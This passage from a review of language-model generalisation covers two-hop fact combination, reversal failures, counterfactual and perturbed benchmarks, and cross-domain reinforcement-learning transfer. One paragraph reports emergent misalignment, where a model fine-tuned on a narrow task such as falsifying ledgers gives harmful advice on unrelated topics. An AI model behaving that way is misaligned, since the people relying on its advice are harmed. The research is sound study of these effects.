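One possible explanation is that the model stores the facts in the wrong order. A transformer processes its input through a fixed series of layers, and no layer can use the results of a later one. To answer at once, the model has to look up Russ's spouse before it reaches the layer that holds the spouse's birthplace. If facts ended up in random layers, about half would be in the right order, so this problem alone would not reduce accuracy to chance. Balesni and colleagues tested the idea by training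 the marriages into earlier layers of Llama 3 and the birthplaces into later ones. Neither this nor extra training that pushed the model to represent the spouse internally partway through made a difference.

They suspect that the model represents the same person differently as an output and as an input. Training on "Russ is married to Hay" teaches the model to output Hay, while training on "Hay was born in Showing" teaches it to use Hay as an input. The internal representation that works as an output may not work as an input. Writing the name down would solve this because the model would then read "Hay" as ordinary text.

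Models did better when the facts were less isolated. Llama 3 answered some combined questions without written reasoning if both facts had appeared in the same training document or were both in the prompt. It could also combine an invented fact with a real one. In 17 small sets of training data, the researchers linked fictional people to real things, such as a favourite programming language, and then asked who created that language. The model recalled over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones. It answered about 20% of the combined questions, compared with the roughly 64% expected if it had always combined the facts it could recall. Balesni and colleagues could not explain why one real fact made so much difference.

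On its own, the experiment with two invented facts would suggest that these models cannot combine facts without writing anything down. Tests on real facts can overstate this ability, because both facts, or even the answer, may appear together in the pretraining data. Balesni and colleagues found that frontier models also did worse without written reasoning on questions that require combining real facts, although the gap may be narrowing as models grow.

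The failure may have little practical effect for models that routinely write out their reasoning. But the question about Russ's spouse includes the link between the two facts, which shows the model what to look up. Gick and Holyoak's tumour problem has no such clue pointing to the story of the general. Success on two-hop questions with written reasoning is therefore closer to what their students did after the hint than before it.

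### Inferring a rule that no document states

Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested a kind of transfer that looks harder than reversing a sentence, but it worked better. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances and compass directions between known cities and five places labelled only with numbers, using about 5,000 examples for each place. One example gave the distance from "City 50337" to Sydney as 16,900 km. City 50337 was Paris, but none of the training documents contained this fact, and every known city in the data was at least 2,000 km from the hidden one.

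The model named the correct city 56% of the time when asked directly which city a number stood for, even though it had never seen a question of that form in training and had to answer without writing out any reasoning. It could also use this knowledge to answer questions about the hidden city. When asked which food people commonly eat there, with dishes from neighbouring countries as the alternatives, it assigned an average probability of 57% to the correct dish.

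In other tests, the training examples contained only the results of a hidden rule:

- **Arithmetic functions:** GPT-3.5 trained on inputs and outputs of 19 functions, such as adding 14. It could write definitions for most of the simple ones and work backwards from output to input, but it had trouble with more complex ones.
- **Biased coins:** Models trained on individual coin flips. Their accuracy in naming a coin's bias was low, but models trained on a coin with an 80% bias consistently gave the answer "0.8" a higher probability than models trained on a coin with a 70% bias. From that difference, the researchers could tell which coin a model had trained on in 22 of 24 cases for GPT-3.5 and all 8 for GPT-4. Telling these coins apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips, so no single example could have given the answer away.
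- **Unnamed mixtures:** Each training example used one of two functions, with no label to show which. GPT-3.5 identified the pair more often than chance, but its accuracy was poor.

GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that the researchers gave to both. This suggests the ability grows with scale, although the models may also differ in design and training.

Working backwards through a function seems to contradict the reversal curse. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that the model could draw on what it learned about inverse functions in pretraining, whereas nothing in pretraining links an invented celebrity to an invented film. The same reasoning may explain the hidden-city results. GPT-3.5 already had a lot of knowledge about Paris, so fine-tuning only had to connect a new label to it. That would also fit Balesni and colleagues' finding that models can combine a new fact with a real one but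 not with another new one. On this account, new knowledge transfers more easily when it attaches to something the model learned in pretraining, but neither experiment was designed to test that. The amount of data also differed, with thousands of measurements for each city but only 30 wordings for each celebrity.

*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) extends this work to training data that contains facts and, separately, behaviour that one of those facts would explain. It uses this idea to explain an earlier finding that models learn more from sources that proved reliable during training. Such a model has used one part of its training data to interpret another, although no document identified which sources to trust.

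### The same fact in the weights and in the prompt

Berglund and colleagues noticed that a model could easily reverse a statement that was in its prompt. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, compared the two settings systematically by giving Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the same invented material either through fine-tuning or in the prompt. On reversed questions about the invented celebrities from *The Reversal Curse*, the fine-tuned model scored close to zero, while the model with the documents in its prompt made almost no mistakes.

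The gap was smaller in other tests. One used 100 comparisons between nonsense animals, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". Another described 110 categories of animals and objects, with nonsense words replacing the real ones so that the model could not rely on what it had already learned. Fine-tuning alone now gave some correct reversals, probably because the model could also infer the answers from related facts. A model that has learned that eagles have wings, for instance, can guess that they are birds without reversing "birds include eagles". The prompt still gave better results overall, but it hardly helped when the documents stated only the larger category that a category belonged to and the model had to deduce everything else about it.

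Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025), in *Latent learning*, explain the difference with the sentence "Plato taught Aristotle":

1. During training, the model reads the sentence and learns to answer "Who did Plato teach?" Each correction to the weights makes "Aristotle" a more likely answer to that question.
2. Nothing in this example pushes the weights towards answering "Plato" when someone asks who taught Aristotle. The model may have learned to reverse other statements of this kind, but the training does not apply that skill here.
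3. If the sentence is in the prompt when the reversed question comes, the model has both names and the relation between them in front of it. It can now apply its general skill at reversing statements.
4. If the sentence is missing, the model depends on weights shaped by a different question, and the new question may not bring out the fact.

The term "latent learning" comes from experiments with rats in the 1920s. Rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty ignored the food and water in a maze, but when they later became hungry or thirsty, they went straight to the right place. They had learned something with no immediate use. Lampinen and colleagues argue that language models mostly fail to do this. In one experiment, they trained transformers from scratch on codebooks, each of which replaced 40 symbols with others. The models could recite a codebook, and they could encode a message when the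 codebook was in the prompt. But they could not encode from memory using entries that had never been used for encoding in training, even though they could recite those entries.

One remedy is to add the missing inferences to the training data. In the Gemini experiments, the researchers had a model read the documents in its prompt and write out rephrasings, reversals and other consequences, then fine-tuned on these and the original documents. Accuracy on the reversed celebrity questions rose almost to the level achieved with the documents in the prompt, and in several other tests it exceeded that level. The method makes the learned knowledge more flexible, but it requires extra computing during training, and someone has to decide in advance which kinds of inference to generate.

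Another approach is to store the original documents and add the relevant ones to the prompt when a question comes up. In *Latent learning*, this almost eliminated the failures on simple reversals and codebooks, but brought smaller gains on the nonsense categories. In a maze where the system had often passed certain objects but never had to find them, retrieval helped, but performance stayed far below its level on familiar goals. The system also had to be trained to use information in its input. When training lacked examples with a fact and its reversal side by side, accuracy on held-out reversals fell to about 12%, even with the right document in the prompt.

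These results show what retrieval could achieve at its best, because the researchers always supplied at least one relevant document. Real systems have to find that document themselves. This is easy for a reversed sentence, since a search for "Aristotle" will find the relevant text. It is harder for a problem like the tumour puzzle, where the useful document is about an army and a fortress and shares few words with the question. Retrieval also gives a deployed system access to new information without changing its weights, so it offers some of the benefit of continual learning.

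Fine-tuning sometimes works better than putting the material in the prompt. Treutlein and colleagues put up to 200 of their examples in GPT-3.5's prompt and got worse results on all five tasks than they did with fine-tuning. On three tasks, including the hidden cities, the prompt was essentially no help. They did not let the model reason in writing and had not tried to optimize the method, and early trials with GPT-4 went better. Still, the difference makes sense. A model can use a fact from its prompt in many ways, but it may need training on thousands of examples to pick up a pattern that no small sample shows clearly. A firm that wants a model to follow its accounting policies might do best to put the policies in the prompt and fine-tune on its past entries.

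### Planetary orbits and the law behind them

Scientists value general laws partly because a law learned from one problem applies to many others. Kepler described the shape of planetary orbits well enough to predict them, while Newton's law of gravitation also applied to falling objects and the tides. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked which kind of knowledge a transformer acquires from orbits. They trained a model with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. Its predictions for unfamiliar solar systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means that predictions match the true values exactly.

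Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the model to predict the gravitational force on a planet. Under Newton's law, this force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. A model that had been using this law to predict orbits should need few examples to learn to predict the force. They supplied the true force at 1% of the points in our solar system, and the model predicted the force at the other points poorly.

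In a larger test, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the model on thousands of solar systems and used a program to search for the formula that best matched the model's predictions. They repeated the search on five samples and got five different formulas, none of them Newton's. Three left out distance. The same program found the correct law every time when it was given predictions from a simple predictor that used the true masses and positions, so the search method could find that law. They concluded that the model had learned separate shortcuts for different situations.

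They also ran a small test on three commercial models from mid-2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model the path of a planet and 10 values of the force on it, and asked it to fill in the other 440. Most of the results were poor, even though these models had been trained on a great deal of physics. The prompt described the planet and its sun, but no version of it identified the values as forces, so the test cannot distinguish a model that fails to recognise the relevant law from one that can't apply it.

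A model can transfer well to related tasks without having learned the underlying structure. Vafa and colleagues trained another transformer on records of the board game Othello and then fine-tuned it to report which player had more pieces on the board. It scored 95.6%, compared with 75.4% for an identical model that had not seen the game records. But training on the records made no difference on a direct test of whether the model treated different sequences of moves as equivalent when they led to the same board. When the researchers fine-tuned models to draw the board, the drawings were often wrong but had the same legal next moves as the real board. The models had kept the information that helped them predict moves, and much of it was useful for related questions. Across the five types of network in the study, those that did better on the direct tests also tended to transfer better, although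 five is a small sample for a correlation.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the failure to the way Vafa and colleagues set up the problem. The original model received positions as codes for 7,000 small intervals along each axis, rather than as ordinary numbers, and at the start of training the codes for neighbouring intervals had nothing in common. Liu and colleagues found that the trained model had only a rough internal map of space. Without accurate distances, it had little chance of finding a law that depends on them.

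They trained new models on ordinary coordinates, with random noise added to keep small errors from building up. When a model could see 100 past positions, it represented the shape and size of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). When it could see only two, it represented the force almost perfectly (about 0.999). Newton's law needs only two successive positions to determine the next one, so the restriction favoured a solution based on forces. But the researchers could choose this restriction because they already knew the law. On Chollet's measure, the restriction would count as prior knowledge supplied by the developers.

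Models with the longer history also predicted orbits more accurately, because fitting an ellipse to many points is less sensitive to noise than calculating forces from two points. Training for accurate prediction therefore favoured Kepler's kind of knowledge over Newton's, even though Newton's would be more useful for other problems. Liu and colleagues showed that another program could read the force from the internal activity of their force-based models, but Vafa and colleagues had already objected that a model may contain such information without using it. Liu and colleagues did not test whether these models learn new physics tasks faster. A fair test would repeat the original fine-tuning experiment on them.

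### Broad changes from narrow training

A model fine-tuned on an invented fact can fail to recall it when the word order changes, but fine-tuning sometimes transfers much further than developers intend. In 2025, Betley and colleagues described emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow task makes it behave badly on unrelated questions. A hypothetical model fine-tuned only to falsify ledgers, for example, might begin to give harmful advice on other subjects. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the effect is broad but varies considerably from question to question. None of the training schedules they tried clearly avoided the wider damage while teaching the narrow task equally well. A model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning helped predict how badly it would answer afterwards. Fine-tuning also shifted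 that activity in similar directions for the training questions and the unrelated ones, which suggests that the narrow training had altered something the model uses across many subjects.

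## Tests that alter a familiar task

Few people can retrain a commercial model without its accounting material to measure that material's effect, but anyone can alter a familiar task while keeping the required skill the same. A researcher might change surface details, such as the names and amounts on an invoice, or a rule, such as when the tax year starts. The researcher might also change the form of the question, such as by asking for a calculation of depreciation instead of a definition. If a system scores 97% on familiar invoices and 60% on altered ones, up to 37 points of its original score may have depended on familiarity. The true figure is lower if the altered invoices are harder or if the system misunderstood the change. Most disputes about these tests concern one of those two possibilities.

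### Addition in base 9

Ordinary arithmetic uses base 10, in which a column that reaches ten carries 1 to the next. Base 9 has only the digits 0 to 8, and a column carries at nine. When 27 and 35 are added in base 10, the 7 and 5 make twelve, which leaves 2 in the column and carries 1, giving 62. In base 9, twelve is one nine and three left over, which leaves 3 and carries 1, giving 63. Anyone who understands carrying only has to change when they carry. A system that has memorized base-10 sums, or that still carries at ten, will answer 62.

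In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 and three other models 1,000 two-digit additions in each of five bases. When told to reason step by step, GPT-4 got 98.2% right in base 10 and 38.6% in base 9. To test whether the models knew when to carry, the researchers also asked them which number comes after a given one. GPT-4 answered 90% correctly in base 9, so misunderstanding the instructions can explain only a small part of the drop in accuracy.

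They made similar changes to other tasks. These are some of GPT-4's results with step-by-step reasoning:

| Task | Change | Familiar version | Altered version | Check that the model understood the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | Base 9 | 98.2% | 38.6% | 90.0% |
| Predicting the output of Python programs | Lists are numbered from 1, not 0 | 73.5% | 24.8% | 90.9% |
| Judging whether a conclusion follows | Premises contradict common sense | 98.8% | 82.7% | 97.4% |
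| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swap starting squares | 87.8% | 53.6% | 100% |
| Locating objects from compass directions | North and south swap | 98.0% | 71.0% | 100% |

Guessing would score 50% on the chess task, which means GPT-4 kept little of its skill there when the task was altered. It still did better than chance on most of the other tasks. Models that did well on the familiar versions also tended to do well on the altered ones, which suggests that some of their skill was general.

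The altered tasks may simply be harder. *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) breaks addition in base 8 into converting the numbers to base 10, adding them, and converting the answer back. A model that adds two numbers this way must make three conversions, so if it got each one right 90% of the time, it would score 73% even with perfect addition. Wu and colleagues discussed the same problem for transposing melodies to another key. They replied that using the indirect method may itself be a sign that the model depends on the familiar version, since a direct method is available.

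The scores in other bases are better evidence that familiarity matters. GPT-4 scored 60.2% in base 8 and 74.0% in base 16, both common in computing, but only 56.5% in base 11. Base 9 is closer to base 10 than base 8 is, and there is no obvious reason it should be harder.

Adding 16 worked examples to the prompt removed most of the gap. GPT-4 then scored 88.4% in base 9 and 99.9% in base 10, a difference of under 12 points, down from about 60. In base 8 the difference disappeared. The examples may have taught the model a method or led it to use one it already had. Either way, the original drop shows how much GPT-4 depended on help and greatly overstates what it could not do. Wu and colleagues did not test people, but they expected people would also do worse when short of time and could adapt if given longer.

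### School problems with new names and numbers

GSM8K is a popular set of more than 8,000 grade-school word problems, and its popularity makes contamination likely. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 of its problems into templates and produced 50 versions of each, with different names and numbers. They also made versions with extra conditions, and versions with an extra detail that has no effect on the answer. They tested 25 models, including these four:

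| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | Two more conditions | Irrelevant detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | 44.8% | 22.4% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were matching patterns from their training data instead of reasoning formally. The results with new names and numbers only weakly support this. GPT-4o's score hardly changed, and many of the other drops are small relative to the uncertainty in the original scores. A model that gets 95% right in the long run will usually score from 91% to 99% on a set of 100 questions. Ivanova and colleagues argued that a proper statistical test should account for this uncertainty, and Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant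 under those assumptions. Most models scored higher on the original problems, as would be expected from contamination, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

Extra conditions, such as a third price band and a discount on a phone bill, make a problem take more work for anyone, so the scores in that column partly measure difficulty. The o1-preview model, which OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering, did about as well on these problems as on the simpler ones.

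The irrelevant details caused much larger falls. In one problem, a boy picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 190, but both o1-mini and a Llama 3 model subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Children may make this mistake too, since school problems rarely contain irrelevant numbers, but Mirzadeh and colleagues had no human results for comparison. Some questions are also arguably ambiguous. One asks how much more some loaves cost than some muffins "if we plan to donate" a few of each, and a reader could reasonably leave out the donated ones.

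Still, every model did much worse when problems included irrelevant details. Adding eight solved versions of the same problem without those details to the prompt made little difference for several models, though it helped some weaker ones a lot. The evidence that irrelevant details hurt the performance of 2024 models is therefore stronger than the evidence that new numbers do.

### Results from 2026

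Small models still lose points when the names and numbers in a problem change. All three tested in *From Implicit to Explicit* (2026) scored lower on GSM-Symbolic than on GSM8K. Their scores on the altered problems depended heavily on training. Llama-3.1-8B scored 52.9% on GSM-Symbolic with no extra training, 70.7% after fine-tuning on worked solutions, and 79.6% after training that focused on how the quantities in a problem relate.

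*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) applied seven kinds of change, at increasing strength, to the same 100 problems that Mirzadeh and colleagues used. The stronger models largely coped with changes in wording and format. They did worst on questions with impossible premises, where the right response is to point out that there is no answer. Like the kiwi mistakes, this suggests that models tend to treat every question as a well-formed exercise.

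Changes in format can also cause errors unrelated to the skill being tested. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) presented problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, in 13 altered forms, some of which scrambled the text or encoded it visually. Most of the leading closed models kept much of their accuracy, while open-weight models, which anyone can download, lost a great deal. Claude Opus 4.6 was an exception among the closed models, with an average fall of 52%. The paper attributes this to the model mistaking oddly formatted text for an attempt to attack it. If that is correct, the fall reflects the model's safety training and is weak evidence about its mathematical ability. All the models did relatively well when only the wording changed.

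Giving models a calculator or programming language does not solve the problem. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) found that models were less robust on GSM-Symbolic when they wrote a program to compute the answer than when they reasoned in words. Arithmetic at this level is no longer a weak point for models, and running a program does not correct a misreading of the question.

Altered tests also become familiar in time. The implementation of GSM-Symbolic in *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives* (2026) creates new problems by filling templates with different names and numbers. Developers can train on such problems too, and a high score would then not be evidence of developer-aware generalisation.

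*Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) uses a design that addresses several of these objections. The researchers wrote pairs of problems that look alike, but the standard method fails on the second problem, for example because a common approximation may not hold in that range. They counted a failure on the altered problem only if the model had solved the original. They also calculated in advance the exact wrong answer that the standard method would give.

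Failure rates ranged from 36% for the weakest of nine model configurations to 3% for the strongest. Several models gave the same wrong answers that the researchers had predicted, and in the clearest case seven of the nine configurations did so. Extra difficulty alone would tend to produce varied mistakes, so these matching answers are strong evidence that the models were following a familiar method where it did not apply. Extended reasoning reduced the problem for every model but did not eliminate it. Models therefore still overuse familiar methods in 2026, although the strongest systems now rarely do so on this test.

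### Defining a concept and using it

An examiner who asks an accounting student to define depreciation usually assumes that a correct definition shows understanding. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) examines when this assumption is justified. People misunderstand concepts in a limited number of predictable ways. Someone who thinks the three lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will give the wrong definition and write haikus with the same mistake. A few well-chosen questions, which the researchers call a keystone, can therefore rule out every common human misunderstanding. The same questions are a valid test of a model only if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways as people. A model has "potemkin understanding" if it answers the keystone questions correctly but gets other uses of the concept wrong.

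They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. When a model had defined a concept correctly, they asked it to use the concept in three ways:

| Task | Published failure rate | Share of answers wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether an example fits the concept | 0.55 | about 27.5% |
| Write an example that meets set conditions | 0.40 | 40% |
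| Edit an example so that it fits, or no longer fits | 0.40 | 40% |

For the first task, the researchers published twice the error rate so that guessing, which would get half the answers wrong, would score 1. The published 55% therefore means that 27.5% of the answers were wrong.

Some of these tasks are much harder than giving a definition. In one, the model had to illustrate two psychological biases while avoiding a third. In another, it had to judge whether the writers of Reddit posts showed particular biases, and the correct answer was the majority view of three psychologists. People who can define these biases might also disagree about the posts. Mancoridis and colleagues gave examples of mistakes that they believed no person who understood the concept would make, but did not measure how often people fail the same tasks. They did test whether a single correct definition was too little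 evidence of understanding. Requiring several correct classifications as well made a model's later answers only modestly more reliable.

Another of their tests doesn't depend on expert judgement. They asked a model to write either an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it separately which of the two it had written. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, compared with about 2% for the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. Despite its consistency, DeepSeek-R1 still failed 39% of the writing tasks and 52% of the editing tasks.

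Longer reasoning can make a model worse at spotting a bad definition. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) describes 78 cases in which two reasoning models accepted a falsified definition that at least one ordinary model had correctly rejected. Sometimes a model's written reasoning identified the flaw in the definition, but the model accepted it anyway. The paper acknowledges that people would also find such subtle changes difficult to spot.

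These results show that, for the models tested, a correct definition of a concept is poor evidence of the ability to use it. They do not show how far models differ from people. The tasks name the relevant concept, so the fair comparison is with Gick and Holyoak's students after they received the hint, when most of them succeeded.

### Larger problems, combined methods and new methods

A change in a mathematics problem may require more of the same work, a combination of known methods, or a different method altogether. Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, used 40 problem generators to test these kinds of generalisation separately:

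| Kind of generalisation | Practice problems | Test problem |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory: the same method on a larger problem | Count the rectangles in an octagon | Count the rectangles in a 12-sided figure |
| Compositional: two methods combined | Find the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers; find the roots of a polynomial | Find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials |
| Transformative: a different method | Count possible words by listing the cases | Count all arrangements, then subtract the invalid ones |

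The first tests covered four reasoning models from early 2025: DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini and o4-mini. All four were nearly perfect on the simplest problems, but their accuracy fell towards zero as the problems grew. Some decline is expected of any solver, since one that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a 100-step solution without error only 37% of the time.

Some of the failures, however, seem to come from guessing rather than from mistakes in calculation. Sun and colleagues studied DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers to problems about matrices. As the problems grew, the share of its reasoning spent on calculation fell from about 65% to under 40%, and the share spent on guesses rose. The calculations it did do remained accurate. The model apparently knew the method but often didn't follow it through, so a low score on large problems may understate what it had learned.

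To control what a model had practised, the researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with reinforcement learning on about 1,000 problems at a time. Training on easy problems often helped with somewhat harder ones of the same type. On one family of logic puzzles, accuracy rose by 61 points at the practised levels and 53 points at the harder level. In geometry, the gains were 31 and 8 points. For greatest common divisors, however, accuracy on the fifth difficulty level was only 3% after training on the first four.

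Training raised accuracy on some individual skills by as much as 70 points, but usually added 6 points or less on problems that required combining two skills. The best pairs gained 7.5 and 15 points, and replacing either skill in a pair with a related one reduced the gain. Transfer shrank as the practice problems had less in common with the test, as Thorndike and Woodworth's theory would predict.

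Training almost never led the model to a new method. Accuracy on most of the transformative problems stayed near zero, and the one clear improvement, of 10 points, came on easier variants that the old method could still solve. In another case, training improved the model's accuracy on familiar matrix problems but cut its accuracy on unfamiliar ones from 70% to 40%. This is negative transfer, because training reinforced an approach that interfered with solving the unfamiliar problems. Results from a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 1,000 problems are a poor guide to how the largest systems would perform, since their developers train them on far more varied material.

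## Experiments that train in one domain and test in another

Sun and colleagues trained a model on some kinds of mathematics and tested it on others. Researchers can also use this design with domains that differ more, such as mathematics and programming. They train a separate copy of a model in each domain and test every copy in all of them. The results form a transfer matrix, with a row for each training domain and a column for each test. The diagonal cells show how much each copy improved in the domain it was trained in, and the other cells show transfer between domains.

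Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, built such a matrix from Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model with 4 billion parameters. They used reinforcement learning (RL) with verifiable rewards and gave each copy 5,000 problems from one domain. The logic problems were all of one type, in which the model must work out which speakers are lying, while the puzzles came in 36 types. The matrix shows the gain in percentage points between the first and last steps of training:

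| Trained on | Mathematics test | Science test | Logic test | Puzzle test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | **+25.7** | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | **+27.3** | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | **+76.6** | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | **+26.7** |

Practising logic raised the model's mathematics score almost as much as practising mathematics did, but practising mathematics added 9 points in logic, a small fraction of what logic practice added. Mathematics improved whatever the model practised, while puzzles improved very little unless the model practised puzzles. Thorndike and Woodworth's theory of identical elements can't fully explain this pattern, because two tasks share the same elements whichever one the model practises first.

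Small differences in the matrix mean little, because the four copies' first mathematics scores ranged from 36.4% to 41.8% even though all four started from the same model. A larger problem is that the model started below chance on the science test, GPQA. Each question offers four answers, so guessing would score 25%, but the model scored about 10% at first and 19.6% after training on mathematics. A model that does worse than chance is probably failing to give its answer in a form that the grading program can read, so some of the apparent transfer to science may be the model learning to finish its answers properly.

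### Which domains gain from training elsewhere

In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) found a similar division among six domains. They trained copies of Qwen2.5 with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 examples from each domain. Mathematics, programming and science all gained from training in other domains. Logic, questions about tables, and simulation (predicting what a program will do without running it) gained little unless the model was trained on them directly. The pattern was much the same in the larger model, which follows instructions better from the start, so answer format is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

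Cheng and colleagues attribute the division to pretraining. The Qwen models' pretraining data included a great deal of mathematics, code and science, and RL in almost any domain seems to bring that knowledge out. Training in other domains helped much more with easier mathematics and programming tests than with competition problems. Training on harder problems also narrowed the benefit. When the researchers trained a model mainly on difficult mathematics instead of a mixture, its score on AIME, the American mathematics competition, rose from 15.8% to 21.7%, but its score on HumanEval, a basic programming test, fell from 82.3% to 73.1%.

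In *Can One Domain Help Others?*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested whether training in mathematics, programming or puzzles improves performance in the other two, also with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Training on mathematics raised the average puzzle score by 13.4 points but lowered the average programming score by 3.2. Training on puzzles added 7.0 points in mathematics and 3.9 in programming. Training on code lowered the base model's mathematics score by 3.3 points, but it mostly improved the mathematics and puzzle scores of a version that had already been fine-tuned.

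Programming scores fell much further when the mathematics training consisted only of Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The average dropped from 67.5% to 29.6%. However, the model probably did not forget how to program, because its scores on two similar programming tests moved in opposite directions after it trained on a different set of mathematics problems. Its HumanEval score rose from 70% to 82%, while its score on MBPP, another test of short Python programs, fell from 65% to 39%.

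The wording around the question is a more likely explanation. Li and colleagues trained a model on logic puzzles and then tested it with three templates, the standard instructions and markers that surround each question. Its MBPP score was 3.0% with one template, 51.8% with another and 64.4% with the third. A fine-tuned version of the model scored 73.2% on a mathematics test with its training template and 1.8% with another. In each comparison, the weights and questions stayed the same. A score in a transfer matrix can therefore be wrong by tens of percentage points for reasons unrelated to the skill being tested.

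In *Reasoning Gym*, Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) report some of the largest gains between domains. They wrote programs that generate and grade more than 100 kinds of problem, and used them to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Training on algorithmic tasks, which involve carrying out a procedure step by step, raised the model's algebra score from 23.8% to 52.9% and its geometry score from 0.8% to 23.2%. Practice at following procedures would plausibly help with algebra.

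Training on games also raised the model's algebra score by 21.8 points, which is harder to explain as a transfer of skill. The model learned few gaming skills that it could carry over. In a related experiment, practice on some games raised its score on an unfamiliar one from zero to only 3.3%. The training therefore more likely improved something general, such as how carefully the model set out its work. But training on algebra or games slightly lowered scores on puzzles in the style of Chollet's ARC.

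The results also depended on the model. After practice on the generated mathematics problems, the Qwen model gained 9.7 points on MATH, an established test, but a Llama model of similar size gained only 1.1. Qwen may have gained more because its pretraining included more mathematics, which would have given it more knowledge to draw on.

### Law, medicine and finance

Mathematics, code and logic puzzles have definite answers and reward careful step-by-step work, but much paid work has neither feature. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) added tests of legal, medical and financial knowledge, and compared 18 open models with their pre-RL versions. On average, RL raised scores by 2.9 points in the domains used for training and lowered them by 3.2 points in other domains.

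Individual models' results varied widely around these averages. Eight of the 18 models got worse even in their training domains, and six improved outside them. One programming model gained 30 points on code and lost 23 elsewhere, while a larger model from the same family gained about 25 points on both. The models' developers used different data and methods, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the training domain.

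Hu and colleagues trained three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 40,000 problems each, one copy in mathematics, one in programming and one in knowledge-based subjects. Mathematics training also improved programming, but neither mathematics nor programming training helped with the knowledge tests. Overall, the mathematics copy gained 3.1 points in its own domain and lost 1.8 outside it. When the researchers repeated the mathematics training on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, it gained 6.5 points in mathematics and 1.4 outside. The 1.4-point gain is small but statistically significant, which weakens their claim that the lack of transfer is inherent to this kind of training.

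The copy trained on knowledge questions improved in mathematics but got worse on the knowledge tests. Hu and colleagues suggest that loosely structured reasoning includes the structured kind. A simpler reading is that mathematics scores rise after almost any RL, as in the matrix above, and that a question about a drug trial has little in common with one about a contract. In one of the 18 existing models, training on financial questions didn't help with medicine or law either. This lack of transfer between subjects matters more to an employer than the gain in mathematics, because a firm that trains a model to check invoices would also want it to read leases.

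### Rewarding a model's own answers or copying another's

The training method may affect transfer as much as the subject does. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce worked solutions, while RL rewards it for reaching correct answers through solutions it generates itself. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on the same mathematics problems, starting from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. For supervised fine-tuning, a larger model wrote the solutions, and the researchers kept only those that had correct final answers.

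| Test | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0% | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| Science (GPQA) | 42.6% | 55.9% | 57.7% |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7% | 68.6% | 65.4% |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7% | 21.9% | 40.6% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2% | 42.3% | 70.0% |
| Questions about a passage (CoQA) | 10.0% | 1.7% | 28.2% |

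Both methods taught the model mathematics and raised its science and planning scores, but only supervised fine-tuning lowered its performance on the last three tests. Huan and colleagues found that RL also changed the model's internal activity and word choice less than supervised fine-tuning did. This makes sense because RL strengthens answers the model already tends to give, whereas supervised fine-tuning trains it to imitate another model's writing line by line.

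Huan and colleagues summarised transfer by dividing a model's average relative gain on other tests by its average relative gain in mathematics. This index is misleading when the gain in mathematics is small. A second supervised model, trained on shorter answers without long reasoning, learned much less mathematics than the RL model, yet its index for science, programming and planning was 742, compared with 80 for the RL model. Most of both figures came from the planning test, because its starting score was so low. Taylor and Stone's transfer ratio has a similar weakness.

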